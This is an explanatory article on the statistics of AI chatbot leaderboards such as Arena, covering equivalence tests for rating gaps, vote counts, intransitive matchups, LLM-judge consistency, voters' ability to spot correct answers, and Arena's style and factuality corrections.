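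The equivalence result for Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 has a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. It still holds if every published figure is rounded in the least favourable direction, which would extend the interval to 9.5 points on one side. A week later the scores were 1502 ±8 and 1503 ±3, and the interval for the gap, −8.2 to 6.2, was still inside the margin, though most of the votes were the same as the week before.

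The two models passed the test partly by luck. Even if they were exactly equal, models with scores this uncertain would pass only about a third of the time. Their published scores happened to match to the nearest point, and they would have failed with a gap of more than 2 points.

The calculation also assumes that the errors in the two ratings are independent, but ratings from the same fit are not quite independent. A direct battle between the models raises one rating and lowers the other, which makes the gap more uncertain. An opponent whose rating is too high raises the ratings of both models that play it, which makes the gap less uncertain. The leaderboard does not list correlations between scores, but the 90% interval stays within 10 points unless the correlation is below about −0.96, which is implausible when each model meets many others. Krishnamachari's stricter 95% version would fail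 at a much weaker negative correlation, about −0.19.

### How many battles, and what margin

Direct battles between two models avoid the question of correlated errors, but it takes a lot of them to show equivalence. If the models are truly equal and there are no ties, the number needed for an 80% chance of passing the test is

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × 0.5 / m)²

with the margin m expressed as a difference in win rate. A 10-point margin is 1.44 percentage points and needs about 10,300 battles. A 20-point margin is 2.88 percentage points and needs about 2,600. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the cost.

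| Margin in points | Win rate at the margin | Battles without ties | Total battles if 23% are ties | Prompts on which one model could win every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 55.6% | 690 | 890 | 11% |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,600 | 3,300 | 5.8% |
| 10 | 51.4% | 10,300 | 13,400 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 50.7% | 41,400 | 53,400 | 1.4% |

Singh's formula uses 0.84 where this one uses 1.282, and would give 7,500 battles for a 10-point margin. With that many battles, each one-sided test succeeds 80% of the time if the models are equal, but both succeed only 60% of the time. Singh's recommended numbers of test questions are therefore about 28% too low for 80% power.

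All these numbers apply when the true gap is zero. If the true gap were 5 points, showing that it is under 10 would take about 30,000 battles, not counting ties.

No pair of models on Arena is likely to have nearly this many votes. Arena's 9.2 million votes average about 100 for each of the 90,951 possible pairs of its 427 models. Carbon had been in only 4,262 battles by 22 November. Any claim that two models are within 10 points of each other must therefore rest mostly on their results against other opponents.

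Adding more indirect votes, meaning votes from each model's matches against other opponents, does not always make an estimate more accurate. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran simulations based on Arena votes for closely related models, such as two versions of one model. About 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Estimates from indirect votes remained off by 2.5 percentage points, or about 17 rating points, however many votes were added.

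Krishnamachari advises basing the margin on something substantive, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise, rather than on a round number. For a preference leaderboard, one can start from the last column of the table, which assumes that the models are evenly matched on all other prompts. With a 10-point margin, one model could win every battle on 2.9% of prompts and the two would still count as equivalent. A company choosing a model for small talk with customers might accept that, but it would be a poor basis for saying that a rival has caught up on the hardest problems, which may make up less than 2.9% of prompts.

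Under a 39-point margin, the gap that Stanford HAI called effectively closed, two models could count as equivalent even if one won every time on about one prompt in nine and they were evenly matched on the rest. For claims about difficult work, it makes more sense to test on difficult prompts alone than to shrink the margin for the whole leaderboard, which would require many more votes.

Analysts also have to choose the margin before they see the data. If someone sees a 90% interval that ends at 16.4 and then chooses a margin of 20, the test can no longer fail. The same objection applies less strongly to the worked pairs above, because their scores were public before anyone applied a 10-point margin.

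### The "near-lossless" claims

AI developers also make equivalence claims about compressed models, often describing them as nearly as good as the originals. A compressed model stores its internal numbers with fewer bits, so it takes less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Singh audited 17 such claims from research papers, companies' descriptions of their models and software vendors' documentation, and ruled one ineligible because its supposed quotation did not appear in the source.

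None of the remaining 16 sources stated a margin in advance. Ten described the loss only in words, such as "negligible". The other six gave numbers, but these were measured results rather than limits set beforehand. None released the answers to individual questions on the tasks their claims covered, so outsiders can't rerun the comparison.

Singh does not call any of the 16 claims false, but five gave too little information to assess. Singh checked the other 11 against a uniform margin of two percentage points and found that ten had used enough test questions. The exception was the paper on GPTQ, a widely used compression method, which used 1,838 questions when an estimated 2,010 were needed. That shortfall depends on an assumption about how often the compressed and original models disagree. The usual formula for 80% power gives higher thresholds, so the finding that ten used enough questions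 is somewhat generous.

Many of the tests behind such claims are too small to show either equivalence or a difference. Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons of a compressed model with its original. In the older group, mostly hobbyists' versions of models from 2023, 5% were demonstrably equivalent within two points, 27% were detectably different, and 69% were neither. In a newer group from a single company, 78% were neither. The two models had the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

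### What makes the intervals too narrow

The calculation for Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 used the published intervals without adjustment, but there are several reasons to think such intervals are too narrow for how people use them.

With 427 models on the board, about 21 of the 95% intervals would miss the true score even if every interval were perfectly calculated. The model in first place is also more likely than most to have had good luck, as is the best of several variants a company has tested.

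Searching many pairs for an equivalence raises the same problem. The top ten models on 22 November form 45 pairs, and 12 of these, all between Anthropic models, pass the equivalence test at 10 points. Reporting the passes from a search of all 45 would require a stricter standard. A simple one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. With it, the interval for Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 widens to ±14.8, and the pair no longer passes. Only three of the 12 pairs still pass, and all three include Opus 4.6, which has more than 84,000 votes. Krishnamachari advises declaring the main comparison beforehand and correcting all the others.

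Repeat voters are another reason. Someone who likes short answers tends to favour the same models every time, so their fiftieth vote adds less information than a new voter's first. Krishnamachari treats the user as the unit of analysis in such cases, even if each user contributes many events.

Suppose 1,000 people cast ten votes each and the correlation between one person's votes is 0.05. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, times what 10,000 independent votes would give, so the interval should be about 20% wider. A bootstrap can allow for this by resampling whole voters instead of single battles. Bakshi and colleagues did this for their measure of how lopsided the votes are between related models. Resampling voters gave narrower intervals than resampling whole families of models, so repeat voting was not the largest source of uncertainty there. It could still matter more for the rating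 of a new model with a few thousand votes.

The most direct evidence is how far the votes scatter around the ratings' predictions. If votes were independent and followed the odds that the ratings imply, the squared differences between actual and predicted results, each divided by its expected size, would average about 1. Bakshi and colleagues found an average of 1.71 in Arena's log of votes up to August 2024, and 1.13 in a smaller set from 2025. Multiplying an interval's width by the square root of this average allows for the extra scatter, and makes intervals 31% wider for the first set and 6% wider for the second.

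For Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 2025 factor widens the 90% interval from ±8.0 to ±8.5, and the models still test as equivalent within 10 points. The 2024 factor widens it to ±10.4, which is too wide to show equivalence within that margin.

The lower factor for 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that the ratings fit better. The 2024 log had about 430 votes per pair and the 2025 set about 90, and the same misfit produces a larger factor when there are more votes. A rough calculation suggests that in both years a pair's real win rate typically differed by about two percentage points from the rate its ratings predict. That is equivalent to about 14 rating points, which is more than the 10-point margin. Two models with equal ratings may therefore not be evenly matched against each other, however many votes the ratings are based on.

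## Intransitive matchups and the limits of a single score

The real win rate between two models can differ from the rate their ratings predict because the ratings use one number per model to describe every matchup.

### The product rule

In the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add up along a chain of models:

log-odds(A beats C) = log-odds(A beats B) + log-odds(B beats C)

Adding log-odds means multiplying odds, so Bakshi and colleagues call this the product rule. Under this rule, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C 69% of the time, as in the example of Ash, Birch and Cedar.

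Ordinary standards of consistency are weaker than the product rule. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) applies this standard, among others, to language models' choices. Strong stochastic transitivity, which Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) adopt in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and B beats C, which means at least 60% here. A win rate of 62% for A against C would meet both standards but fall seven points below the product rule's prediction.

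Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an exact test of whether one score per model can reproduce all the win rates. It can if and only if the log-odds of each model beating the next sum to zero around every loop of models, such as A to B to C and back to A.

### Three equal ratings without parity

Suppose that Oak beats Pine, Pine beats Rowan, and Rowan beats Oak, each in 60 of 100 battles. The log-odds around the loop add up to 1.22 instead of zero, so no set of ratings fits all three results exactly. Each model has won 100 of its 200 battles, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same rating and predicts an even contest for every pair. Yet no two are at preference parity, because a 60 to 40 result corresponds to a 70-point rating gap.

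More votes make this problem worse, because with a million battles per pair the confidence intervals would be so narrow that every pair would pass the equivalence test at a 10-point margin.

When the product rule fails, the ratings also depend on how often each pair of models meets. If Oak and Pine met 1,000 times and the other pairs 100 times each, with win rates unchanged, an unweighted fit would put Oak at 1030, Rowan at 1000 and Pine at 970. Arena's weights correct for uneven pairings, but an even mix of opponents is still a choice that affects the ratings.

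A single score can even reverse a head-to-head result when there is no cycle. In an example adapted from Xing, Spruce beats both Willow and Yew 60 to 40, and Willow beats Yew 88 to 12. But Willow's fitted score is about 20 points higher than Spruce's because Willow has 128 total wins to Spruce's 120.

### How consistent voters produce a cycle

A cycle doesn't require anyone to vote inconsistently. These 100 voters each have a fixed ranking of the three models and always vote for the one they rank higher:

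| Voters | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Oak | Pine | Rowan |
| 20 | Pine | Rowan | Oak |
| 20 | Rowan | Oak | Pine |
| 20 | Rowan | Pine | Oak |

Oak beats Pine with the 40 votes in the top row and the 20 in the third. Pine beats Rowan with the top two rows, and Rowan beats Oak with the bottom three. Every result is 60 to 40. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described the problem in 1785.

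If every voter has a fixed ranking of the models, a three-model cycle can be only moderately lopsided. Each voter can agree with at most two of the three results, so the three win rates add up to at most 200%. If the win rates are equal, each is at most about 67%. The same limit applies if the cycle comes from different kinds of prompt instead of different groups of voters, with each model stronger on some kinds than on others.

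Voters can also disagree deeply without producing a cycle. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two electorates choosing among six models, *a* to *f*. In the first, 60% of voters rank them from *a* to *f* and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the second, ten equal groups of voters each have a different ranking. Each pair of models gets the same 60 to 40 result in both electorates, so a Bradley-Terry fit returns the same leaderboard. In the second electorate, every voter's favourite is among the top three, but in the first, the top three are the models that 40% of voters like least.

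Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard for such cases called local stability. A top-*k* list is locally stable if, for every model outside the list, no more than 1/*k* of voters prefer that model to everything on the list. The top three fail in the polarised electorate because 40% of voters, more than a third, prefer *f* to all of them. To see whether this could happen on a real leaderboard, the researchers simulated voters whose tastes clustered around Arena's rankings for 20 categories of prompt. The Bradley-Terry ranking failed for the top four and top five models when the clusters were tight, for the top five when they were looser, and not at all when tastes were widely scattered. Because the voters were simulated, this shows that a failure is possible with Arena-like rankings but doesn't measure how often real users are left out.

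A 50–50 split is the important case for a parity claim. It could come from voters who hardly care which model they get, or from two camps that each strongly prefer a different one. A company that serves only one camp would be wrong to treat the models as interchangeable.

Some evidence of such camps comes from Moondra and colleagues, who fitted a separate ranking to the Arena votes in each language. These rankings separated the models much more sharply than rankings fitted to random groups of votes. The researchers also report that 72% of decisive (non-tied) votes cancel against an opposite vote on the same pair. That is weaker evidence, because the figure would be the same if every voter chose the stronger model of each pair 64% of the time. Each ranking was tested on the votes used to fit it, which makes small groups look more unanimous than they are, and some groups had as few as 50 votes.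 Differences between languages may also reflect skill, since a model can be worse at Arabic.

### Cycles in Arena's votes

Xing looked for violations of the product rule in 57,477 Arena battles. Dropping ties and every pair with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing then split the pairs' log-odds into a part that one score per model can reproduce and a cyclic remainder, which accounted for 4.2% of the total variation.

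Chance alone produces some cyclic variation, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the Bradley-Terry model. The simulated sets had an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and only 0.8% of them reached the observed share. The excess was still significant when Xing required at least 50 or 200 votes per pair, and it was largest for coding prompts.

This is good evidence that Arena's votes break the product rule, though the violation is small. After allowing for sampling noise, using one score per model loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit carried by a vote between evenly matched models. The evidence doesn't show what causes the violation. Xing's theory is that voters pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, but he notes that pooling votes from different people and prompts could produce the same pattern.

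### Votes between related models

Bakshi and colleagues tested a case where choice theory predicts that the rule will fail. The rule follows from an axiom proposed by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959, which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers retold with buses. If a commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time, and the city adds an otherwise identical blue bus, Luce's axiom implies that the commuter will take each a third of the time. A real commuter would probably still take the train half the time and split the other half between the buses.

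Similarity should also affect choices between two options. People compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so the better one should win more often than its general appeal implies. The same should apply to language models that are near-copies, such as successive versions of one model.

The main data were 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, Bakshi and colleagues labelled every pair as versions of one model, sizes within one generation, other models from one lab, or unrelated. They then added a multiplier *k* to the Bradley-Terry formula:

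log-odds(A beats B) = k × (a − b)

The multiplier measures decisiveness, or how lopsided a pair's votes are compared with what the rating gap predicts. It is 1 for unrelated models. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

| Relation | Pairs tested | Multiplier, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | Same votes, ties as half-wins | Multiplier, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
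| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied a win rate of 60.3%. These win rates correspond to rating gaps of 105 and 73 points.

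Bakshi and colleagues got similar results from a check that doesn't depend on the formula. For each pair of models, they compared the log-odds from direct matchups with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against shared opponents, using separate votes for each. The direct log-odds were 1.28 times the implied log-odds for pairs that differed in version, 1.23 times for pairs that differed in size, and 1.10 times for models from one lab. For unrelated models the ratio was 0.99, almost exactly the 1.00 that follows from the product rule.

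Launch timing does not seem to explain these figures, although Arena often pits a new model against its predecessor just after launch. The multiplier for versions rose to 1.64 when Bakshi and colleagues dropped every model's first four weeks, and unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other showed no effect. Counting ties matters more. When a tie counts as half a win for each model, as it does in Arena's ratings, the multipliers shrink to between 1.06 and 1.19, so the published ratings misstate these matchups by less than the headline figures suggest.

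The newer votes, 135,634 on 53 models from April to July 2025, show the same pattern. All three multipliers are above 1, and together they differ significantly from what Bradley-Terry predicts. But there are too few votes to clearly establish any one of them by itself.

### Why near-copies tie more often and still separate more sharply

One explanation treats each answer's appeal as the model's general strength plus noise that varies from battle to battle. If two models' noise is correlated, much of it cancels when a voter compares their answers, and a small difference in strength becomes easier to see. With equal variances and a correlation of ρ, and no correlation between unrelated models, the multiplier is

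k = 1 / √(1 − ρ)

The multipliers of 1.37, 1.26 and 1.12 correspond to correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. These correlations are lower bounds, since unrelated models probably share some training data and tendencies too.

Related models also tie more often. Different versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes and different sizes in 43%, compared with 35% for unrelated models. The noise explanation accounts for both the extra ties and the more lopsided results if voters call a tie whenever the difference between two answers is too small to matter.

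Suppose one model is better by 0.3 standard deviations of the noise, and voters call a tie when the answers are within 0.65 standard deviations of each other. If the models' noise is independent, 35% of battles end in ties and the better model wins 62% of the rest. If the noise has a correlation of 0.47, ties rise to 45% and the better model wins 67% of the rest. Correlation makes the gap between the two answers vary less, so it falls inside the tie zone more often, and when it falls outside, it is less likely to favour the weaker model. Bakshi and colleagues didn't fit a model with a tie zone like this, but the example's tie rates are close to those they report.

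How similar two answers look also predicts how decisive the votes are. In the 2025 votes, similar wording was such a strong predictor that the family labels added little, but in the 2024 votes the labels still mattered. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor than wording in both years.

Voters who like one company's style would favour all of its models, which could also produce this pattern, and Arena's data can't separate that effect from the effect of similarity between two answers. Xing's theory about attention fits less well, because it predicts that pairs which are hard to tell apart should look less decisive, but near-copies look more decisive.

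### Adding a third answer

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't test Luce's axiom directly. Bakshi and colleagues tested it with LLM judges. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 English prompts from Arena, and four judges from different companies made 138,400 choices among two or three answers.

The test was a version of the bus example. Some menus offered judges answers from two related models and one unrelated model. In others, a second unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the related models. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of judges choosing the original unrelated model over the remaining related one should be the same in both. Those odds were about 11% higher when both related models were present (95% interval 5% to 17%), so the added related model took proportionally more votes from its relative than from the unrelated model.

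Much of this shift may come from pooling different prompts, since related models tend to do well on the same ones. Comparing choices within each prompt cut the shift to about 3%, with an interval that includes zero, though two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. In a separate set of ratings by 1,396 people, the effect was clear for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1. The evidence from menus is therefore weaker than the evidence from Arena's head-to-head votes.

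### Cycles in the verdicts of LLM judges

A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts on three answers are cycles. Measured rates are usually far lower.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models judge answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against one reference model. When GPT-4-Turbo compared three models' answers, its verdicts were intransitive for 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gave intransitive verdicts for 21% to 23% of instructions. This was partly because the judges' choices depended on the order of the answers.

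These cycles mostly disappeared in the totals. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, no model-level cycle remained among the 20 models, but the product rule still failed slightly. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, so under that rule the two should have done equally well against any third model. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%, a difference of 33 rating points.

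The choice of reference model affects the ranking. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using each one in turn as the reference, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank on every list. A full tournament with a Bradley-Terry fit agreed slightly better with Arena's ranking than AlpacaEval did, with a rank correlation of 96.4% instead of 95.0%.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found cycles in 0.8% to 4.1% of triples when four LLM judges compared summaries of news articles. They stress that 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. The share of articles is higher because each article had eight summaries, and so 56 triples in which a cycle could occur. For the judge with the 0.8% rate, cycles scattered at random would appear in about 36% of articles, close to the actual 33%. More worryingly, cycles sometimes clustered.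 For one article, 30% of one judge's triples were cyclic, which is no better than chance.

Better judges are usually more consistent, but having them reason before the verdict may not improve consistency. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made pairwise verdicts more accurate but more cyclic. Xu and colleagues also found more intransitive verdicts when judges reasoned first.

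The rate of cycles also depends on what is being compared. In *Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026), LLM judges decided which of two software licences was more permissive, and only 1% of 129,766 triples were cycles. Permissiveness is close to a single scale, whereas answer quality has several parts. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) examines conflicting criteria by treating measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters, and finds at least one cycle among models in 51 of the 57 subjects of a knowledge test. A subject counted if it had one cycle among many combinations of models and measures, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find but not that they are common.

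Some of the inconsistency is systematic. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examined language models' choices in moral dilemmas and found violations of strong stochastic transitivity that sampling noise can't explain. One model's choices may therefore resemble those of a group of voters with different rankings. Judging answers is a different task, so it is unclear whether the same holds for LLM judges on a leaderboard.

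### How much a single score gets wrong

The errors hardly affect the order of a leaderboard. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the ratings for family relations, models in the 2023–24 data moved by 2.2 points on average and none moved by more than 8. No two versions or sizes of a model swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, for which the product rule holds well.

More flexible models don't predict votes much better either. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes a method that can represent cycles because it gives each option several numbers instead of one, and the method works on data constructed to contain cycles. When Bakshi and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to Arena's votes, it barely improved predictions of votes it hadn't seen. Xing's cyclic patterns are real, but they appear to be too weak to learn pair by pair.

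The errors matter more for the odds between related models. On held-out votes from 2024, plain ratings gave log-odds for these models that were about 9% too close to zero. Parity claims often compare related models, such as the two Gemini models at the top of Arena's board and the 12 Anthropic pairs that passed the 10-point equivalence test.

The effect on these pairs is modest. A multiplier can't create a gap between models with equal ratings. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same-lab multiplier of 1.06, which uses Arena's treatment of ties, would widen the 90% interval from ±8.0 to ±8.5 points. Even the larger multiplier of 1.12 would give ±9.0, and the pair would still pass. However, these multipliers come from older models. When Bakshi and colleagues learned a correction from the 2024 votes and applied it to the 2025 votes, they couldn't establish that it improved the odds.

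A more reliable remedy is to compare the two models directly. Bakshi and colleagues simulated a company using a fixed number of decisive votes to estimate how often its new model beats an older related one. The table gives the typical error in that estimate, in percentage points.

| Votes on the new model | Against other opponents, plain ratings | Against other opponents, corrected for relatedness | Directly against the older model |
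|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The corrected estimates keep improving after the plain ones level off. But the simulation assumes the company knows the right multiplier, and the test on newer votes gives little reason to expect that it would.

About 260 direct votes between two models bring the standard error down to 3 percentage points. That is enough to notice a 60 to 40 matchup like those between Oak, Pine and Rowan, which equal ratings would hide, but showing that two models are equivalent within 10 rating points takes 10,300 votes.

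## What human voters reward

Enough direct votes between two models can show that people choose them equally often. Whether this means the models are equally good also depends on what people reward, because Arena voters pick the better answer and decide for themselves what "better" means.

A vote is good evidence of quality when the voter can check the answer and cares whether it is right. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see if it works. A vote is much weaker evidence when the voter can't check, for example when two confident answers disagree about the side effects of a medicine. When the voter wants something other than correctness, such as a funny birthday poem, the voter's preference is itself the measure of quality. The Bradley-Terry fit treats all these votes alike.

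### Questions with a right answer

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, tested how well voters recognise a correct answer. From Arena's votes of April to July 2025, they selected 2,773 mathematics prompts with a definite solution. Two language models graded both answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the 2,143 battles on which the two models agreed.

In 23% of these battles, or about 490, exactly one answer was right. Voters chose it 74% of the time, with a margin of error of about four points. They tended to make mistakes on complex formulas and precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. Voters would probably choose the right answer less often on harder questions, since this sample included only problems that two language models graded the same way.

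Both answers were right in 67% of the battles, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of those. They picked a winner 72.5% of the time across all prompts in the dataset, so ties are more likely when both answers are correct. Other votes look close to arbitrary. More than 1,000 prompts consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79% of those battles, although the answers often hardly differed.

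When both answers are correct, no single style explains which one voters choose. Jung and colleagues labelled 50% of the winning answers as concise and 48% as elaborating beyond the minimum.

### How two models draw level

Voters' mistakes shrink the rating gap between a more accurate model and a less accurate one. Let r be the chance that a voter picks the right answer when only one is right, and assume that voters split evenly in all other battles. Then

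win rate of A = 0.5 + (r − 0.5) × (accuracy of A − accuracy of B)

Questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in their accuracy. The table converts the resulting win rates into rating points.

| Chance that a voter picks the only right answer | Lead from a 10-point accuracy gap | Lead from a 30-point accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35 | 108 |
| 74% | 17 | 50 |
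| 60% | 7 | 21 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

If voters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the rating gap between two models is zero, however many percentage points more accurate one of them is. Two models can therefore have the same rating even though one is more capable, if the mistakes that separate them are too subtle for voters to notice.

Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026 could come from an accuracy gap of about 4 percentage points if voters recognise the right answer 74% of the time, or 10 percentage points if they recognise it 60% of the time. The lead could also have nothing to do with accuracy, because voters rarely split evenly on differences other than accuracy.

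Style can close the rest of the gap between Elm and Fir, the invented models that solved 90% and 70% of a set of accounting problems. If their errors are independent, exactly one of them is right on 34% of the problems. If voters choose the right answer in 74% of those battles, Fir needs to win only 57% of the remaining battles to finish level with Elm, and a neater layout might be enough to do that.

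### The imitation models of 2023

Researchers ran into this problem soon after ChatGPT's release, when several groups trained small open models on its answers and reported that these models nearly matched it. LMSYS, for example, claimed that its Vicuna model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by training models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) of ChatGPT conversations and similar data.

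Seventy-one paid crowd workers compared an imitation model's answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers also tested the models on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual knowledge drawn from Wikipedia.

| Model | Score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B before imitation training | 20 |
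| LLaMA 13B trained on general ChatGPT conversations | 15 |
| LLaMA 13B trained on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 |

General imitation of ChatGPT made the model worse at recalling facts but made its answers look like ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT used a list, the model also used one 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time after the most training. ChatGPT itself, answering the same prompt again, used a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged 98% of the trained model's answers authoritative in tone, up from 57% before training. One answer to a machine learning question had the same overview, list of differences and closing summary as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that workers without expertise or much time miss such errors.

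The 70% figure includes ties, so it may make the models look closer than they were in the votes. If every "equal or better" verdict had been a tie, ChatGPT would have had a 65% win rate, counting ties as half a win, which is a lead of 108 points. The workers also judged answers to prompts that other people had written, whereas Arena's users judge answers to their own prompts.

Newer studies found a milder form of the same pattern. Voters in the study by Jung and colleagues did much better than chance but missed the right answer about a quarter of the time. When Arena audited the facts in its own battles in 2026, it found only a weak positive correlation between how much people like a model and how accurate its claims are. Neither result comes from imitation models, so they show that preference is still an imperfect guide to accuracy, but not that imitation still fools voters as it did in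 2023.

### Style control

Arena's first correction was for style rather than accuracy. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry fit: length, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The formula becomes

log-odds(A beats B) = (a − b) + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄

Here a and b are the models' strengths, each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each c is that feature's weight. The fit estimates the strengths and weights jointly from the votes. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the two answers' combined length, so it is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

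If the weight for length were 0.5, a model that always wrote answers twice as long as its opponents' would win 54% of battles against equally strong models. This advantage is worth 29 rating points, which the model would lose under style control.

Length mattered much more than the other three features. When the rankings were adjusted for all four, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On the leaderboard for hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest.

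Li and colleagues warn that the correction relies on observed votes rather than an experiment. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it more accurate. The correction can't separate these two effects, so it may penalise a model for something that voters were right to reward.

Arena later added emoji and tone to the style features it controls for, using a language model to label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Controlling for tone, emoji and formatting lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7. These results are also observational, so cheerful answers may win partly because they are better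 in other ways.

Jung and colleagues found 81 decisive votes on political or historical disputes in which one answer took a side and the other presented several views. The answer that took a side won 54% of the time (interval 44% to 65%), so the votes show no clear preference for either approach.

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document boards both with and without style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search board's default went back to the version without style control in August 2025, because style affects votes differently there. The entry implies that style control was already the default on other boards, so the text scores that news outlets copy are probably style-controlled. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for length and formatting, as Arena's style control does, and also for loading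 time.

In May 2026, Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases, adding a term to the fit for each. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through, and voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat.

A tie under style control means voters would split evenly if the two models wrote at the same length and in the same format. This is useful to a buyer who plans to specify the format anyway, since an instruction can shorten an answer but can't supply missing knowledge. The tie doesn't show that the two models make mistakes equally often, because style control doesn't measure whether answers are correct.

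### The factuality adjustment

In July 2026, Arena added a ranking that accounts for factual errors. Arena samples battles at random, splits each answer into single claims, and keeps those that a web search could settle, such as a president's age but not whether the president is doing a good job. A system of AI search agents then estimates the probability that each claim is true, and Arena calibrates these estimates against verified claims.

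The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and the win counts for more when the difference is larger. If only one answer contains checkable claims, that answer ties when the claims are true overall and loses when they are false, so an answer never loses for making no claims.

A single fit then combines these results with the votes. It chooses the ratings that minimise

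0.75 × (misfit to the votes) + 0.25 × (misfit to the factual results)

plus a small penalty on extreme ratings. For example, if two models split their votes evenly but one wins 60% of the factual comparisons, the fit for that pair alone gives a combined win rate of 52.5%, a lead of 17 points.

Arena has labelled more than 2 million claims this way, over 1.3 million of them from about 130,000 text battles. It rated 87% of the claims in text battles as true. The average answer contained five claims, so there were about two false claims for every three answers. The share of true claims was highest in mathematics and lowest in legal and government questions.

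| Models | Effect of giving factuality more weight |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT, SpaceXAI's Grok | Scores rise or stay flat |
| Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini | Scores fall or stay flat |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 | Scores fall heavily |
| Most open-source models | Scores fall |

Arena reports that people generally prefer Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models are generally more factual. If a Claude model and a GPT model have equal ratings, the GPT model is therefore likely to be more accurate. Preference and factuality rankings can also differ within a company. When Arena published its results, the Gemini 2.5 models were still Google's most factual, although Google had released newer Gemini models.

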